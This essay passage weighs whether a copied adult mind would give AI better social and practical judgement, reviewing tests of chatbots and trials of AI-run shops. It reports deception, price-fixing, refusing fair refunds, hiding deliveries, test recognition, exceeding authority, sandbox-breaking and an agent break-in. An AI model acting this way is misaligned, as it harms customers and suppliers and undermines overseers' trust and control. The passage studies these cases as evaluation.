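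For people, the recordings are a serious limit. Ordinary brain scanners track blood flow in small blocks of tissue that each contain a great many cells, and they are much slower than the cells' signals. The manager also couldn't walk round the depot while being scanned, though she could read old complaints.

### Judges and fund managers

The bus company would learn most from a test on an experienced professional's own work. Two studies come close to such a test, but each covers only one kind of decision.

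*The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) used 18,937 rulings by French appeal courts on where children should live after their parents separated. French law leaves judges a lot of freedom in these cases. A language model extracted the facts from each decision, and simpler programs predicted whether the child would live with the mother, the father or both. Zambrano trained some programs on a single judge's past rulings and another on rulings by many judges.

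The best single-judge models reached an F1 score of 92.85 per cent, compared with 82.63 per cent for the general model, which had 20 to 100 times as much data. F1 combines how many cases of each outcome a model finds with how often its predictions of that outcome are right. The single-judge models did not transfer to other judges. This is good evidence that professionals have stable habits of their own, and that a model can learn some of them from their records.

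The result is less impressive than the top score suggests. Two-thirds of the children went to live with their mothers, so a program could do fairly well by always predicting that. The facts also came from the court's written decisions, which may describe a family in a way that supports the outcome. Judges can also be consistent without understanding the families they rule on. Appeal judges seldom learn how a child fared later, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions they have little chance to correct a mistaken habit, and a model fitted to their decisions would copy it.

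A model might also recognise a famous judge and repeat what it has read about him. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) guards against this by removing the judge's name. The model receives only the facts, the legal question and a profile compiled from the judge's earlier opinions. Comparing the results with those from runs without the profile shows how much the profile helps. Anyone testing a twin of a well-known professional would need a similar precaution.

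Cohen, Lu and Nguyen (2026), in *Mimicking Finance*, trained models on the trades of American investment funds between 1990 and 2023. The models correctly predicted 71 per cent of the funds' decisions to buy, sell or hold a share, significantly more than always predicting the most common action would have. Managers with longer careers were easier to predict.

But the least predictable managers earned the best returns, beating the most predictable ones by a total of 0.79 per cent over the following year. Even within one manager's portfolio, the holdings that the models predicted poorly did better than the rest. The models had learned the managers' routines but failed to predict most of their most valuable decisions.

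This may be partly specific to finance, where a predictable trade is less likely to be profitable because others can make it too. The personnel manager's routines remain useful when someone copies them. If she always asks to see the rota before discussing a complaint about it, her twin should do the same. It is harder for the twin to reproduce the occasional case when she ignores the rota and asks who has been given Christmas off.

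### The test that is still missing

No published study appears to have built a digital twin of an experienced professional and tested it across that person's job, including how it deals with people as a situation develops. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do office work, still lists digital twins for professional work among future applications.

The bus company could start with its own files, building the twin from the manager's older cases and holding back her last fifty to test it. For each of these, the company would give the twin only the information she had at the time and have it predict what she did next. It could then compare the twin's predictions with those of the same language model without her records, and with the guesses of colleagues who had worked beside her. To learn whether a decision was also good, the company would need to know what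 happened afterwards, such as whether the driver stayed or the complaints stopped.

The choice of cases and records would affect the result. A twin fitted mainly to interviews would learn how the manager explains herself, and people's explanations can be much better than their conduct, as EVR's were after his brain surgery. Records of what the manager did, including the cases she regrets, would be more useful than another questionnaire.

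Even with fifty good files, the company could test only whether the twin predicts her next step. The files show how a driver answered the question she asked, but not how he would have answered if her twin had asked a different one. Once the twin does something she didn't do, the company has to let it talk to real people, or to actors playing them, to see whether it can still settle the dispute.

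## Tests of social understanding in AI trained on text

The bus company planned to compare its digital twin with a language model that had none of the manager's records. That model would still have learned a good deal about drivers and supervisors from what people have written about favouritism at work in novels, advice columns, tribunal judgments and management textbooks. This makes the fourth premise, that other kinds of AI have less practical understanding, harder to defend than it was before language models existed.

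The 2026 memo on brain emulation applies this argument to values. Its author thinks language models already contain a rich model of human values and moral reasoning. One commenter on the forum essay against emulation research describes language models as a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know. If this is right, a copied adult would add only what people have not written down, or what a model has failed to learn from their writing.

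The emulation would also need to add a lot to justify the computing power it uses. By the memo's estimate, the chips needed to run one emulated person could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a current language model.

Suppose a hotel chain wants an AI to advise its managers about guests and staff. Its best manager, who is 52, can tell when a guest who complains about the pillows is really upset about his bill. If writers have described enough cases like this, a chatbot trained on text may be able to tell too, and the chain would then have less reason to model its AI on her mind. Researchers have tested several parts of this ability in chatbots, but they have seldom compared chatbots with people as experienced as she is.

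### Emotions and difficult colleagues

In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five standard tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each question describes a situation and offers several answers. In one, a colleague starts crying as he tells you that he has lost his job and that you will take over his projects. You have a meeting in ten minutes, and you could, for example, listen until he is calmer or promise to talk another day.

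Each model took each test ten times. The researchers compared the results with the scores of the people on whom psychologists had originally tried out the tests:

| What the test-taker has to choose | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| The best way for someone to handle an upsetting situation | 78% | 52% |
| The emotion someone probably feels, or its cause | 78% | 60% |
| The two emotions someone feels together or in turn | 85% | 67% |
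| Helpful thoughts when upset at work | 86% | 56% |
| How to treat an upset colleague or client | 75% | 45% |

The full question lists for the first three tests are online, so the models might have seen some of the questions in training. But they led by 18 to 26 percentage points on those tests and by 30 on each of the other two, so memorisation probably doesn't explain the whole result.

The human scores are a low standard for judging a copied adult. On four of the tests, they came mostly from students, with an average age in the early twenties. The remaining group, online workers, had an average age of about 36. Hartshorne and Germine found that people read emotions from eyes best in their forties and fifties, so the hotel manager might score higher than these groups. For most of the tests, psychologists took the correct answers from theories of emotion or conflict. This favours test-takers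 who know the theories, which were probably in the models' training data. The manager may be good at comforting a crying colleague without having heard of them.

The test of helpful thoughts also measures something different in a model than in a person. A person imagines being angry with an unfair boss and picks the thoughts that would calm her down. In real life she would have to do this while angry. A model only has to recognise which thoughts psychologists consider helpful, so its score of 86 per cent is not evidence of self-management.

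Schlegel and colleagues then had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests and their answer keys. Raters judged 88 per cent of the new situations not very similar to any of the originals, so the model had done more than paraphrase. When 467 people took an original test and its new version, they got 62 per cent of the original questions right and 63 per cent of the new ones. But they scored only 47 per cent on the new test of mixed emotions, against 68 per cent on the original. Some of the new questions may have been too hard, or some of ChatGPT-4's "correct" answers may have been wrong.

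An earlier study, *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024), guarded better against memorised answers by using a teamwork test whose answer key was not public. In each of 12 situations, the test-taker picks the best and worst of four possible actions. The key came from 109 experts' ratings of how well each action would work. Scores run from −24 to +24, and guessing averages zero.

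Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 19.4 and Microsoft's Copilot 17.5, while 276 applicants for pilot training averaged 14.2. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini scored about the same as the applicants. Pilot applicants tend to do better on such tests than the general population, which made the comparison demanding, but they were also fairly young and had not spent decades managing a team. The experts are more like the hotel manager, but their ratings determined the correct answers, so no test-taker could outscore them.

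Some consistent errors also don't show up in the average. In one of the 12 situations, 59 per cent of the applicants found the best action, but none of the five chatbots chose it in any of their ten attempts. If thousands of managers consulted the same chatbot, they would all receive that bad advice, much as the copies of a mediator would share her blind spots. The chatbots could also be inconsistent. On one attempt Gemini picked an action as the best, and on another it picked the same action as the worst.

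Mittelstädt and colleagues warn that a high score does not show that a model would behave well. In people, scores on such tests predict job performance and helpfulness to others, but nobody has established that they do so in a chatbot.

### Working out what someone believes

To see that a guest is angry about his bill, a manager has to work out what the guest thinks has happened. Psychologists test this ability, which is part of theory of mind, with stories about false beliefs. In one story, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and Sam reads the label without looking inside. The test-taker has to say that Sam expects chocolate.

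By early 2023, language models could often answer such questions. The psychologist Tomer Ullman tested how they did it by changing small details in the stories. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. It had apparently learned how these stories usually end, without taking enough account of what Sam could see.

Michal Kosinski's tests, published in 2024, dealt with part of this problem. A model got credit for a story only if it also answered correctly in matching versions where the character knew the truth. GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the 40 tasks, about the same as six-year-olds in earlier studies. Also in 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 1,907 people on a wider range of tests. It did at least as well as people at understanding hints and irony, but worse at explaining social blunders, such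 as a visitor insulting curtains that her friend has just bought. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful but gave no definite answer on whether the visitor knew the curtains were new. When the researchers asked which was more likely, it almost always answered correctly.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers phrased the question, so it is hard to tell how much social understanding a model has. The hotel's staff, asking a model about a real quarrel, would not know which wording gets the better answer.

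Yuling Gu and colleagues found a larger gap in 2024. In one of their stories, Mary picks up a closed tube of crisps that has gone mouldy inside and walks to the till. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that Mary didn't know about the mould. But on stories of this kind, it correctly predicted what the person would do next, such as pay or complain, only about half the time. Its predictions improved a good deal when the researchers reminded it of its answer about what the person knew. The patient EVR also failed to use social knowledge he had, though he did so when making his own choices, not when predicting other people's.

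All of these models are now old, and current ones may pass the versions with transparent bags or mouldy crisps. Changing the details is still a useful check on newer models, because a model could score well on the familiar version by recognising the story rather than following it.

### Predicting what people will do

A hotel chain also has to anticipate how large numbers of people will react, for example to a card asking guests to reuse their towels. It could test two versions of the card in a few hotels, or ask a language model which would work better.

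Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues studied such predictions in a project that they circulated in 2024 and published in *Nature* in 2026. Their method, in the earlier version, was as follows:

1. They described a person to GPT-4, giving details such as age, sex and politics.
2. They showed it one of the messages from a real survey experiment and asked how that person would respond.
3. They repeated this for many descriptions and for every message in the experiment.
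4. They compared the average responses to different messages, which gave a predicted effect for each.

Across 70 American experiments, the effects GPT-4 predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects. The correlation was just as high for experiments whose results were unpublished when OpenAI trained the model, so GPT-4 can't simply have remembered the results. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, a 2025 review of such methods, reports that GPT-4 was in many cases more reliable than human experts. The high correlation shows that GPT-4 could tell stronger messages from weaker ones, but it could still have misjudged how strong they were.

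Experiments outside surveys seem harder to predict. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, built an automated system that correctly predicted the outcomes of 78 per cent of 276 experiments from well-known economics papers. Its accuracy was very uneven, and was especially low for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas. A hotel manager often needs judgement on these subjects. Because the papers are well known, some of the results may also have been in the model's training data.

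Doing better than experts at this task is only modest evidence against the fourth premise, because DellaVigna and Pope found that experience gives people little advantage at it. A copied expert would therefore have little advantage for a model to overcome. The comparison would be more informative on a task that managers learn to do well through experience, such as predicting which guests will calm down if someone apologises.

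### Courts, agencies and firms

Forecasts of real events provide some evidence about institutions, because many events depend on what a central bank, a parliament or a company will do. The answers also can't be in the training data, because nobody knows them when the model makes its forecast. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (July 2025) compared language models with people who had a good record on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the models did worse. The gap seems to have closed quickly. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a July post from the Forecasting Research Institute. According to the post's title, AI models have "likely reached parity" with superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test made up of questions about future events. Superforecasters are people who have repeatedly done best in forecasting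 tournaments.

This matters for the premise because superforecasters are a much higher standard than students. But they mostly forecast as outsiders, using public information. A superforecaster may predict a ministry's budget very accurately without knowing whom to call when a payment is late.

Older research on courts shows how different these two kinds of knowledge are. In 2002, Theodore Ruger and colleagues compared legal experts' predictions of upcoming US Supreme Court decisions with those of a simple statistical model that used six facts about each case. The model got 75 per cent of the outcomes right and the experts 59 per cent. Some of those experts had worked at the court, and they would have been far more useful than the model to a lawyer preparing to argue there. Zambrano's programs for French family courts were similarly good at predicting rulings but could not have advised a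 parent on preparing for a hearing.

The hotel manager knows institutions mostly as an insider. She knows that the council's food inspector is strict about fridge records and relaxed about paintwork, and that head office approves repairs quickly if she attaches a photograph. Little of this is in text a model could have learned from, unless she mentioned it in an email that the chain lets the model read. A copy of her would know it from the start, so the fourth premise is most plausible for local knowledge. That knowledge also goes out of date fastest, and she could teach a new manager much of it in an afternoon.

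### Persuading people in conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested models in live conversation rather than with multiple-choice questions. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

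The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people's opinions compared with the control group, and how much further the AI models moved them:

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
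|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers picked at random | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament among online workers | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coached debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Even so, no individual persuader in the studies with laypeople and debaters had a higher estimated effect than the AI's average.

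The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed and volume rather than a better understanding of its listeners. The AI replied almost at once with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners could hardly tell which claims were false.

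The researchers had also told the models to persuade by giving information, because earlier experiments had found that this worked best. The models therefore did not have to work out how to approach each listener. Many human persuaders relied more on stories, listening or the other person's values, and their conversations were no more persuasive than those built on facts. Reading the listener well may not have mattered much for this task. But the slowed-down AI still equalled some of the best debaters in the world, which is evidence against the view that text-trained models are clumsy in conversation.

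In another experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average gift by about 21p and the canvassers by about 7p. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. However, canvassers usually work face to face, and in this experiment they could only type.

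When the researchers contacted the participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effects of both on donations were also no longer detectable. All the conversations were between strangers, so the study didn't test how the AI would compare with someone the listener already trusts. Hackenburg and colleagues say experienced negotiators, salespeople or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

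### The difference between a test and a working day

Most of these tests, like the ones EVR passed, begin after somebody has noticed the problem. At the hotel, a receptionist who is about to resign may only become a little quieter than usual. The manager has to notice this while dealing with many other things, decide whether it means anything, and find a moment to ask. Whoever describes the receptionist to a model has already done most of that work, and the model can't help if nobody tells it about her.

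Short questions also leave out the other person's reaction. The persuasion experiments include reactions, but only over a few exchanges and with one fixed aim. Schlegel and colleagues note that real situations are often ambiguous and incomplete, and call for research on whether models can use what they learned about a person earlier in a longer conversation.

The model also faces no consequences for its mistakes. If the manager insults a regular guest, she may lose his business, and she will remember the mistake for years. Schlegel and colleagues see an advantage for models here, because tiredness, moods and personal dislikes often stop people from acting as well as they know how. Goldberg's models of clinicians had the same advantage. But the manager learned partly from the consequences of her mistakes. A chatbot that gives a manager bad advice usually receives no report of the result, so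 it lacks the prompt feedback that Kahneman and Klein think intuition needs.

The hotel chain could run a fairer test with its own experienced managers. It would collect recent cases that nobody has written about publicly and reveal each one in stages, starting with the rota, the complaints and a few remarks overheard at the front desk. The managers and the chatbot would each give their observations, further questions and proposed actions. The chain would then have to rewrite the managers' answers in a common style so that judges could not recognise the chatbot's answers by length alone. Judges who did not know which answers came from the chatbot would compare them, using what later happened to the guest or the receptionist.

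## How AI assistants manage real work

A woman who has run a hospital shop for twenty years may use all three abilities in one morning. She refuses a surgeon a discount without offending him, sends a salesman to the purchasing office because she has no power to sign his contract, and counts a delivery even though the driver is in a hurry. AI assistants have now run shops in trials where they must notice problems and work out responses on their own. These trials therefore test the fourth premise better than multiple-choice questions do. They also test the third way of modelling an AI on a mature mind, because developers train assistants to act as a sensible adult would.

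### Teaching an assistant a character

In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's constitution*, which describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. Askell and Carlsmith wrote most of it, and several Claude models contributed. It is over 35,000 tokens long, tokens being the short pieces of text that a model processes. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, reports that a user had already got one Claude model to recite an earlier version from memory, and that Askell confirmed Anthropic had used that version in training.

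*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) and Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* report two uses of the constitution in training. Claude uses it to write practice material, such as conversations in which an assistant behaves as the constitution describes. Anthropic also uses it to rank responses, so that training can favour the better ones. Suppose a customer demands a refund for a toy that her son has broken. One response might offer the refund at once, another might recite the shop's policy, and a third might ask how the toy broke. The model learns from the ranking which of these the intended character would give.

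*Anthropic rewrites Claude’s guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used to rely more on a simple list of rules. It has kept a few absolute bans, for example on helping to make biological weapons, but now mostly explains principles and expects the model to apply them. Turing's example of a driver facing a red and a green light at once shows why a developer might prefer principles to rules. TechCrunch's *Anthropic revises Claude’s ‘Constitution,’ and hints at chatbot consciousness* quotes a passage in which Anthropic says it cares less about Claude's ethical theorising than about whether Claude can act ethically in a specific situation, which is close to asking for practical understanding.

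A description of good character doesn't explain how stockrooms work, so the model has to learn that from its training text or from practice. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the document's ideals, and in *Persona vectors* it calls shaping a model's character "more of an art than a science". The opinion post *LLMs roleplay characters* claims that the other major laboratories put almost no effort into giving their assistants a coherent character.

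### Where the character comes from

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation of why this kind of training produces something like a person. A language model first learns to predict text by and about many people, real and invented. Predicting what a mean landlord in a novel will say next is easier if the model represents what mean landlords are like, so it learns to simulate a great many characters. Later training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. On this view, a user who talks to Claude is talking to something like a character in a story that the model is writing.

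Marks and colleagues draw on three kinds of evidence. The most familiar is that assistants behave in human-like ways, for instance by expressing distress when they get stuck. This is weak evidence by itself, because Anthropic also trains Claude to respond warmly, as *The persona selection model*, the company's short version of the paper, acknowledges.

Better evidence comes from how training on one subject affects behavior on others. Envisioning's *Persona selection model* explains that training a model on computer code with hidden security flaws can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The account predicts this, since someone who secretly gives a customer unsafe code is probably malicious in other ways too. *Anthropic Proposes Persona Selection Model to Explain AI Assistant Behavior* (2026) adds that the effect disappears if the training examples include an explicit request for harmful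 code. A helpful character might well supply what somebody asked for. The code is harmful in both cases, so the effect seems to depend on what the code implies about the person writing it.

The third kind of evidence comes from inside the models, where Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity that control traits such as flattery and making up facts. This shows that a model represents character traits, but not that all its behaviour comes from a single character.

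Envisioning calls the account a working hypothesis, and Marks and colleagues leave open how completely it explains an assistant's behaviour and whether it will hold as later training grows. If developers reward a model for results for long enough, it might acquire habits unlike those of anyone in its training text. Assistants also do some things that are hard to imagine any human character doing.

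If the account is right, developers can choose from many mature characters without scanning anyone's brain. But just as a novelist can write a convincing shopkeeper without being able to run a shop, a model that has learned to play a sensible adult may not be able to do that adult's work. Anthropic's trial of a shop run by a model gave some evidence of this limitation.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

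In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let a model called Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a small refrigerator, some stackable baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, had to make a profit and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It decided what to stock and what to charge, using these tools:

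- a web search for finding products and suppliers
- an email tool for ordering stock and for asking Andon Labs' staff, who charged by the hour, to fill the shelves
- notes, because the shop's full history was too long for the model to read at once
- the office chat system, Slack, for talking to customers
- control of the prices at the checkout

The emails went only to Andon Labs, which played the wholesaler without telling Claudius.

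Claudius did some of this well. It quickly found two suppliers of Dutch goods when someone asked for a brand of chocolate milk, set up a pre-order service after a customer suggested it, and refused requests for dangerous items. But the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to just under $800, according to aicentral's *AI Runs the Store*. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius.

Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025, in a report also titled *Project Vend*. This phase used two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. Claudius got customer records, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory that always showed what it had paid for each item. It also got two AI colleagues: Seymour Cash, the chief executive, and Clothius, which designed T-shirts and other merchandise. The business grew to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London, and loss-making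 weeks became rare.

### Errors with people

Claudius gave in to customers easily. Some talked it into giving them discount codes, and others then used the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube, a heavy metal novelty that had become popular in the office. It also missed a profitable sale. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

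Journalists did more damage when Anthropic let the Wall Street Journal's newsroom try both the old and the new versions in late 2025, with a starting budget of $1,000. Globes' first-hand account, *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, describes how one of the nearly 70 journalists who could message the older version took more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in a basement at Moscow University. Claudius then announced a free giveaway. Another journalist made up a company rule and told Claudius it was breaking it. Over the whole trial, Claudius gave away almost all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 it had bought for "marketing", and lost more than $1,000.

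Few shopkeepers face 70 people all trying to fool them for fun. The hospital shop manager could also have walked away from a customer who kept telling her she was Soviet. Still, she would have learned in her first year that people who ask for one discount often come back for another. Anthropic suspects that training the models to be helpful made them act like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, their training gave them an adult's kindness without the experience of being taken advantage of.

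### Errors with institutions

In the second phase, an engineer proposed that the shop agree to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and Seymour Cash were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 American law, bans such contracts. Most human shopkeepers have never heard of that law, but a careful one would probably wonder why a snack shop was speculating on onions and ask somebody before agreeing.

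Other mistakes were less excusable. After an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour. It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was well below California's legal minimum. Its training text almost certainly covered minimum wages, so it more likely failed to apply what it had learned.

Claudius also mishandled a vote on a name for its new chief executive. One employee said everyone in their part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It then confused naming the chief executive with appointing one, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won the job. The people overseeing the project had to give the post back to Seymour Cash.

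### Errors in managing itself

The largest single loss in the first phase came from metal cubes, which Claudius had priced without finding out what they cost. For a time, it also told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. When an employee pointed out that a 25 per cent staff discount made little sense if 99 per cent of customers were staff, Claudius praised the point. It later announced that it would end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

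EVR, the patient who could list sensible options and still not act on them, behaved similarly. Claudius's behavior may have a much simpler cause, since it relied on its own notes to know what it had decided the week before. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main difficulties of the first phase.

On 31 March 2025, Claudius made up a conversation with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another company to restock the shop, and claimed to have signed its contract with Andon Labs in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. When it noticed that it was April Fool's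 Day, it invented a meeting at which security had explained the episode as a joke, and went back to work.

Anthropic does not know what set this off. Parts of the set-up misled Claudius, which had been told it was using email when it was using Slack. The persona account offers a partial explanation, because nearly all the shopkeepers in a model's training data are humans with bodies and clothes. *Anthropic unveils new constitution for Claude emphasizing understanding over rule following* reports that Anthropic now also thinks Claude's sense of self may affect its judgement.

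Later models seem less confused about what they are. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* quotes Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, who thinks they have gone from often not realising that they were AI to having "a pretty good grasp" of their situation. But even in the second phase, Claudius and Seymour Cash sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". This is also difficult for the persona account to explain, because few fictional shopkeepers behave that way.

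### What helped

Anthropic counts procedures among the changes that helped most. Claudius had been answering requests with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. New instructions made it research both first, which led to higher prices and longer waits but more realistic promises. Anthropic compares such procedures to an institution's memory because they stop employees from repeating mistakes.

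The AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, helped much less. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and giveaways by half. But it approved Claudius's requests to go easy on customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled refunds. Anthropic notes that Seymour Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. A court would have the same problem if it used one copy of an AI clerk to check another. Clothius did better, apparently because it had a separate job.

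Anthropic changed the models, the tools and the instructions over the same months, so it can't tell from its figures how much each contributed. Its employees had also begun to tire of pestering Claudius for deals. The shop still needed people to stack its shelves and get it out of trouble with customers.

### A simulated year in business

Project Vend had no human shopkeeper working under the same conditions. A simulated version of the business allows a rough comparison with people and lets many models attempt the same task. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500, runs one vending machine for a simulated year, and is scored only on its final bank balance. It pays $2 a day for the site, and the simulation ends early if it fails to pay for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may overcharge it, send something other than what they promised, or go out of business. Customers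 can demand refunds at any time.

The table combines the September 2026 results with an estimate of human performance from Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. The models' figures are averages over several runs, rounded to the nearest $100.

| Who runs the business | Balance after a year | Share of the human estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A strong human strategy (estimate) | about $63,000 | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 | 25% |
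| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,400 | 9% |

The top score has risen by about $822 a month. At that rate, it would take nearly five more years to reach $63,000, though the rate may change.

But $63,000 is Andon Labs' estimate of what a good strategy could earn, and no person has been shown to earn that much. On the original version of the test, the leading models earned thousands of dollars while the human baseline was $844, according to IntuitionLabs. Neither figure measures what an experienced trader would make, so the benchmark is better for ranking models than for comparing them with a mature adult.

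Newer models do not always do better. Claude Opus 5.5 made less money than Opus 5. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that the still newer Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026. The model recognised the test and recalled a paper about it. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also placed only small orders and so missed wholesale prices, whereas the hospital shop manager buys crisps by the case even though she distrusts some of her suppliers.

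The models' conduct has also changed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 lied to a new supplier, claiming that its last distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not been charged for. Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate deliveries and refused most refunds. Opus did improve on price-fixing. Opus 5 had joined or proposed it in all six of its games against other models, while Opus 5.5 considered it about thirty times and always decided against it.

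Claudius gave away too much, whereas some of its successors cheat and refuse fair refunds. Both are failures of judgement about how to treat people, although the simulation's instructions encourage the second kind by making money the only measure of success. Dishonesty doesn't seem necessary for success, because GPT-6 Astra has the highest score and Andon Labs never caught it lying.

### Staying within one's authority

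Some failures in 2026 were more serious than bad bargains. In August METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In October Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude exceeded its authority, including on government websites, though with minimal real-world effect.

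In Anthropic's tests, such overstepping fell steeply over three successive versions of its Mythos model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) adds that the newest version was more likely than other recent Claude models to suspect it was being tested. Anthropic accepts that this makes the model's behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

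### Whether a mature template would have done better

A supporter of copying could argue that these errors show what an AI would gain from the hospital shop manager's mind. She knows when a customer is trying to take advantage of her and who can hire staff, and she remembers on Thursday what she decided on Monday. A developer of assistants would answer that the errors came from missing tools, poor memory and training that made the assistants overeager, and that they are shrinking with each model.

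The developer is right about much of the first phase. Claudius was far more likely to sell at a loss when its inventory did not show what it had paid. The manager would make mistakes too if she could never see her shop and forgot everything she had not written down. A copy of her would need the same tools Claudius needed. It might even be more likely than Claudius to promise to deliver an order in person, because it would remember having a body.

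Better tools do not explain everything, though. In the second phase, Claudius dealt well with honest customers but still believed dishonest ones. The simulated businesses have produced new kinds of bad conduct along with higher profits. Poor judgement also appears outside shops. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes a November 2026 assessment that found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in Mythos 5.2's help with biological research, where it tended to overrate the novelty of ideas.

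No copy of an adult mind has been tried on any of these tasks, so nobody can say how many of the errors one would have avoided. The record gives the fourth premise some support, mainly for recognising when people are acting in bad faith and for knowing the limits of one's authority. It gives much less support for pricing and stock control, where a checklist helped a great deal. The hospital shop manager could write such a checklist in a morning. She would find it harder to write down how she tells a joker from a customer, and a copy would have more to offer there.
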